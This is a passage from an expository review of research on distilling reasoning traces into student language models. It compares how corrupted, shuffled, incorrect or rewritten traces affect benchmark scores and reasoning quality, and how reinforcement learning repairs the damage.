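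The ranking depends on the benchmark. On a set of college mathematics problems, the student trained on mismatched solutions scored 45.1, while the one trained on disordered steps scored only 21.8. On the other four benchmarks, disorder did less harm, with an average score of 60.0 compared with 47.2 for mismatched solutions. Yang and colleagues repeated the undamaged condition with five different sets of ten examples and found standard deviations below 2 points on every benchmark they rechecked, so gaps this large are unlikely to come from the choice of examples alone. The paper is less clear about what the mismatched examples contained. It describes them in one place as sound reasoning paired with the wrong solution and in another as reasoning that does not match the final answer. If the solutions did come from other problems, irrelevance hurt more than disorder on those four benchmarks too.

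Ten short solutions can hardly teach a model to backtrack, and much of the gain probably came from learning to write out an answer in steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the relative harm of different kinds of damage than about long chains of thought.

### Putting the conclusion first

These results matter to companies that sell access to reasoning models, because competitors can train on any reasoning the models display. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Berkeley experiments on structure as a motivation for a defense, which aims to rewrite traces so that people can still follow them but student models learn less from them.

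Their method moves the main intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them and removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". The invented trace might then begin "There are 47 such numbers, because multiples of 15 appear in both lists." Most people who compared rewritten traces with the originals judged the two about equally informative. But a student model writes one token at a time, so it would have to produce the 47 before doing the subtraction.

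Ding and colleagues trained students on the same R1 traces that produced the Berkeley team's headline score. Rewriting the traces lowered a 32-billion-parameter student's AIME score from 54.2 to 46.9, and its average over four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science from 69.8 to 63.7. A 14-billion-parameter student's average fell further, from 60.8 to 49.8. These scores are steadier than the Berkeley ones because each averages 16 answers per AIME problem and four per problem on the other benchmarks.

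Ding and colleagues changed the order and removed first-person talk in the same test, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the new order. In the Berkeley keyword test, removing every "Wait" and similar phrase lowered the score by about 3 points, but Ding and colleagues removed first-person talk of every kind. They also argue that self-talk has a large influence on training, because student models assign it low probability and low-probability tokens cause larger changes to the weights.

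Even so, the result suggests a more specific explanation for the harm from shuffling than the loss of logical consistency that Li and colleagues propose. A trace that puts its conclusions first is consistent and easy for a person to check, but it lacks the work that would let a model reach each conclusion before writing it. Shuffled traces have the same defect wherever a step uses a result that is derived only later. Training on them teaches the student to write results it has had no chance to compute, which would also explain the references to calculations that never took place.

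Order matters less when a model only has to read a finished trace. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of completed traces and, without any training, had the model that wrote each trace state the answer immediately. On the 2025 AIME, shuffling changed the accuracy of three models by at most one point, whereas masking every digit reduced it to zero. The traces usually contained the answer, so the models may only have had to find it. Shuffling mattered more when the models had to write a program from the trace, lowering their scores by 2 to 10 points. *CRoS* (2026) uses a similar test as a training signal, rewarding a model when reordering the lines of its reasoning makes the answer less likely.

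### The revised claim

Li and colleagues shortened the title and weakened their wording in the conference version of November 2025. The February paper has a section headed "Structure Is The Key", while the November version calls structure "a key to the learning process". The February abstract describes the effect of content within individual steps as "minimal". The November abstract reports only that students still gain significantly from wrong content, and that structural damage leads to "smaller improvements" or lower scores. It also limits the finding to fine-tuning on small amounts of data.

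The revision is incomplete. In their list of contributions, Li and colleagues still call structure critical "rather than the content of individual reasoning steps", and in a caption they still call deletion, insertion and shuffling far more damaging than changes within steps.

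## Whether the student learns to reason or to use what it already knows

A student that learns almost as much from wrong traces as from right ones must supply much of the mathematics itself. On this reading, distillation is mainly elicitation, or getting a model to use abilities it already has rather than teaching it new ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before the Berkeley team fine-tuned it, and it may have lacked only the habit of working through problems at length. LoRA performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues took to suggest something similar. Similarly, the ten short examples that helped Yang and colleagues' mathematics model can't have contained much new mathematics.

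### Gains across student models

Li and colleagues trained seven students on the same 17,000 R1 traces. The table shows their average scores.

| Student | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 54.1 | 74.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 34.1 | 63.1 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.5 | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 25.6 | 33.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 36.5 | 41.0 | 4.5 |
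| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 37.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 12.3 | 10.0 |

After training, Llama still scored far below where every other student started. This fits the view that the traces elicit what a student already knows, since traces that taught the missing mathematics should have improved the weak students a great deal.

The two 14B models fit less well. The Instruct model is the Base model after further training, so both should have much the same knowledge. Yet the Base model gained 29 points and finished 6 points ahead. Li and colleagues suggest that gains depend on a student's ability and on how far the traces differ from what it would write itself, but they did not test the two factors separately. The February version of the paper included an eighth student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and reported that seven of the eight improved noticeably. The November version omits both that model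 and the count, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was probably the one that did not improve noticeably.

### Answers already within reach

Li and colleagues also tested how well four of the students did before distillation when given many attempts. They sampled 128 answers to each OlympiadBench problem and used the known solution to pick out a correct one, if there was one. A single answer from the distilled model did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before distillation. Before distillation, Llama solved less than 10 percent of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from training on the traces.

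If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At $p = 0.1$, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 81 percent of the time, so a model can fail a problem on most single attempts and still be able to solve it. The comparison favors the undistilled model because any correct answer among its 16 counts, even though the model can't identify which one is correct. But it also favors the distilled model, which writes much longer answers. A student trained on 4,600 QwQ traces wrote 8,616 tokens per OlympiadBench answer, nearly seven times the 1,275 it wrote before training.

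Yu and colleagues report both kinds of score for their students, before and after training on correct traces. The last two columns give the percentage of problems that a student solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Student | Average before | Average after | Once in 16 before | Once in 16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 50.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 62.8 | 69.6 |
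| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 56.3 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 49.3 | 60.7 |

Before training, every student could already solve about half of the problems or more at least once, and training mostly made success more frequent. The smaller rise in the last column doesn't prove that the students acquired new abilities, because a problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts will usually remain unsolved after 16. With Yu and colleagues' second loss, which gives less weight to improbable tokens, the 4B student's average more than doubled, to 44.1, while the share of problems it solved at least once stayed at 62.5.

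Short worked solutions contain plenty of correct mathematics, but training on them lowered the Berkeley student's score by 12.5 points on AMC and 11.2 on OlympiadBench, in addition to the losses on MATH-500 and AIME described earlier. Evidently, a shortage of mathematical facts did not limit that student's performance.

### Training on problems the student can already solve

Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether distillation draws out what the student already knows. They had two students, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, attempt each DAPO-Math-17K problem eight times, and for each student kept only the problems it solved at least seven times. This left 444 problems for the smaller student and 643 for the larger. They then sampled enough traces per problem to match the size of a training set built from 3,000 random problems. Both students gained about as much from the easy problems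 as from the random ones.

A second test varied the number of problems, from 500 with 128 sampled solutions each to 16,000 with 4 each. Both extremes give 64,000 solutions, from which the team removed the wrong ones. Across four students, average scores on five mathematics benchmarks hardly changed with the number of problems.

Yu and colleagues call their explanation the Behavioral Hypothesis. They divide a trace into factual knowledge, such as theorems, the conditions of the problem and the results of calculations, and reasoning behaviors, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation. According to the hypothesis, a central benefit of distillation is that the student learns the behaviors and applies them to knowledge it already has. The nearly equal results from training on correct and incorrect traces are part of the evidence.

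In a less prominent experiment in the same paper, which may be the most persuasive, Yu and colleagues trained two students on science questions instead of mathematics problems. The 4B student's mathematics average rose from 19.1 to 44.6, slightly more than after mathematics training, and the 1.7B student's rose from 6.9 to 27.2. Science questions can involve calculation, but the students are unlikely to have learned the methods needed for competition mathematics from them.

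These tests rule out the explanation that the student improves by learning the answers to particular problems, but they don't rule out that it learns some mathematics. A trace can demonstrate an unfamiliar method on a problem the student already solves another way, and 500 competition problems still cover many topics. Yu and colleagues don't claim that no knowledge is transferred. Most of their students were base models without the instruction training that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had received, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer and put it in a format the grading software accepts.

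The students do seem to learn something new from long traces. The two losses differ in how much weight they give surprising text. For a token to which the student assigns probability $p$, the gradient of the ordinary loss, which determines the size of the adjustment, is $1/p$ times that of the second loss, so a token with probability 0.01 has 100 times as much influence under the ordinary loss. On short solutions from NuminaMath, the second loss worked much better, with the 4B student scoring 37.4, compared with 22.8 under the ordinary loss. On traces averaging 9,062 tokens, the ordinary loss worked better. Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.4 under the ordinary loss and only 17.0 under the second, where its answers also more than doubled in length to an average of 29,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model trained with the second loss had not learned the improbable steps of long reasoning,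 including when to stop.

### Text close to the student's own

The success of the second loss on short solutions suggests another reason why some correct training text helps so little. The student may spend much of its training adapting to unfamiliar wording. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shape of Thought* that closeness to the student's own distribution (the text it would be likely to produce) can matter more than correctness.

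They trained small student models on three kinds of solution: correct ones written by people, and correct and incorrect ones written by Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger Google model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29 percent after training on the human solutions and 40 percent after training on the incorrect model-written ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 39 and 59 percent. With 1,319 test problems, these gaps are far too large to be chance. On 500 harder problems from MATH, Gemma-2-2B scored only 2 points higher after training on the incorrect solutions than on the human ones (19 percent against 17), a difference that could easily be chance.

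The team then had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Paraphrasing raised the score on MATH from 17 to 20 for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37 for Gemma-2-9B. On a set of programming tasks, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 28 to 46. However, the measured change in closeness was small. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model, fell by 3 percent on the paraphrased mathematics solutions. Something else about the paraphrases, such as a more regular layout, may have helped.

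Closeness also can't replace sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues prompted the same Gemma model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. All the mixtures were about equally predictable to the student at the start of training, with losses between 0.55 and 0.59, compared with 0.86 for human solutions. But after training, the student scored 23 percent on MATH with no flawed solutions, 18 percent when a quarter were flawed, and 8 percent when all were, which was below the 12 percent it had scored before training. Errors of this kind, which hurt the student's performance here, were largely missing from Yu and colleagues' near-correct traces.

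Their experiment with the Countdown puzzle is another exception. The player must combine three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target number. For example, 3, 7 and 45 can make 22 as $45/3 + 7$. All three students scored 0 percent without examples in the prompt and at most 16 percent with four examples.

| Student | Wrong traces | Correct traces | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
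| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 36 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 38 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 34 | 53% |

The shares, calculated from a starting score of 0, are well below those for competition mathematics. Starting instead from the 9 percent Qwen scored with four examples lowers its share to 36 percent. A student with little existing ability apparently needs better examples. But Countdown also differs in that choosing the right operations is nearly the whole task, so a trace that misses the target is an example of failure at the skill the student has to learn. This could also explain the lower shares, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

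### Students trained from scratch

Training a model from scratch removes most of the doubt about what it knew beforehand. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* with 124-million-parameter models, less than a two-hundredth the size of the Berkeley student. They used iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems in which software can check every step. A typical problem states how many animals live in each habitat and how many organs each animal has, then asks for a total. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so a result of 39 becomes 16.

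The team trained the models on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on similar problems and on longer ones. Some models were trained on traces that belonged to other problems. For others, the team scrambled only the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
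| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15 percent, so scores of 17 percent on the longest problems show almost no ability. The 81.7 percent average for traces from other problems is inflated by the many short problems, which the model can solve without a useful trace, and it is still lower than the score with no trace at all. Similarly, replacing every reasoning step harmed Li and colleagues' students more than deleting every step did.

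These results support a limited version of the elicitation reading. The small models learned nothing from irrelevant traces that helped with long problems, and they had no earlier mathematical training to make up for it. Tolerance of bad content therefore seems to depend on what the student already knows. It can't depend on that alone, because scrambling the first 10 percent of sentences didn't hurt the small models' performance. That change destroyed about 21 percent of the tokens' order, but it kept every name and number and left most of the derivation readable.

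The comparison with the Berkeley experiments is loose. The small models were trained on a steady supply of new problems in a fixed format, and Puduppully and colleagues did not test plausible traces with local mistakes. They also warn against extrapolating directly from these models to the most advanced systems.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from scoring final answers, and bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Chandra and colleagues show a trace that counts the ways to choose four courses from six, where English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. The trace counts the three programs with both mathematics courses three times each and omits the six programs with only one. It still reaches the right answer, 9, so it would pass any filter that checks only the result.

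Puduppully and colleagues found this even in the model trained only on valid traces. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5 percent of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6 percent on problems with 23 operations. Over half of those invalid traces had no error in form or arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities.

Distillation can make the written reasoning worse while improving the answers. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical reasoning from a DeepSeek model and tested it on 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 76.3 percent with one answer per question, and from 74.7 to 84.4 percent with a majority vote over 64 answers. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, checked each reasoning step for factual errors and was told to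 ignore style and confidence. The share of steps it judged to contain errors rose from 30.6 to 50.3 percent.

The error rate rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent even on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, so harder questions don't explain the increase. The exact rates depend on the judge, and two other judging models agreed with each other only moderately, but every judge found an increase. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their origin found an error rate of 27.4 percent before distillation, 40.7 percent after it, and 2.4 percent in the teacher's steps.

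The student was therefore not simply copying its teacher's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues argue that it learned an expert's way of explaining without the knowledge to get each claim right. Their analysis of the votes also supports elicitation. On 152 of the 159 questions where distillation changed the majority answer from wrong to right, the undistilled model had already chosen the right option in at least one of its 64 answers. This is weaker evidence than in mathematics because each question has only four options, so some of those answers could be right by chance.

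Errors increased less in larger students, and they did not increase on a set of short science questions. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved in accuracy from 48.6 to 67.6 percent, while its step errors fell from 56.5 to 49.1 percent. That result is hard to explain by elicitation alone, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the traces gave this student competence it lacked. The traces were also short, at about seven steps, so the audit doesn't establish that long mathematical traces have the same effect. It does show that we can't determine from Li and colleagues' scores whether students trained on damaged traces reason soundly.

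### Reinforcement learning after corrupted traces

Many developers distill a model to prepare it for reinforcement learning, which could repair the effects of bad examples. Misra, Vinod and Dai tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), using OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K. They inserted six kinds of error into the training solutions, including wrong operators and missing steps, and carried each error through the later calculations. In some versions they changed only the reasoning or only the final answer.

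Before reinforcement learning, the share of problems solved in two attempts fell from 43.6 percent with clean solutions to 13.8 percent when every solution was corrupt. The model had solved 22 percent in a single attempt before any of this training, so the corrupt solutions left it worse off. It tolerated errors much less than the student in Li and colleagues' study, although the layout of the solutions stayed intact. It was also far smaller, and in a solution of a few lines one error affects a large part of the text. The errors were also more consistent than random digits. When Misra and colleagues inserted random numbers instead, scores fell more slowly than with the other kinds of error, which fits the earlier explanation for the digit results.

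Reinforcement learning then brought the scores back to about 60 percent at every level of corruption. The worst model fine-tuned on corrupted solutions finished 1.8 points below the one fine-tuned on clean solutions. Reinforcement learning reached only 35 percent without any fine-tuning beforehand, but 69.3 percent after fine-tuning on just eight three-line examples of false addition.

Reinforcement learning therefore almost completely undid the damage to final answers in this setting. It is less clear whether the model unlearned the faulty reasoning, because Misra and colleagues did not check the reasoning behind its final answers. The reinforcement learning used the full GSM8K training set with its correct answers, so it gave the model reliable feedback, which the corrupt solutions had not. The eight false additions can hardly have taught the model to solve word problems. They showed it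 where to put its reasoning and how to mark the final answer, which the grading software required in an exact format. With 32 attempts per problem, the model that had skipped fine-tuning solved 80.1 percent, and the others scored less than 10 points higher.
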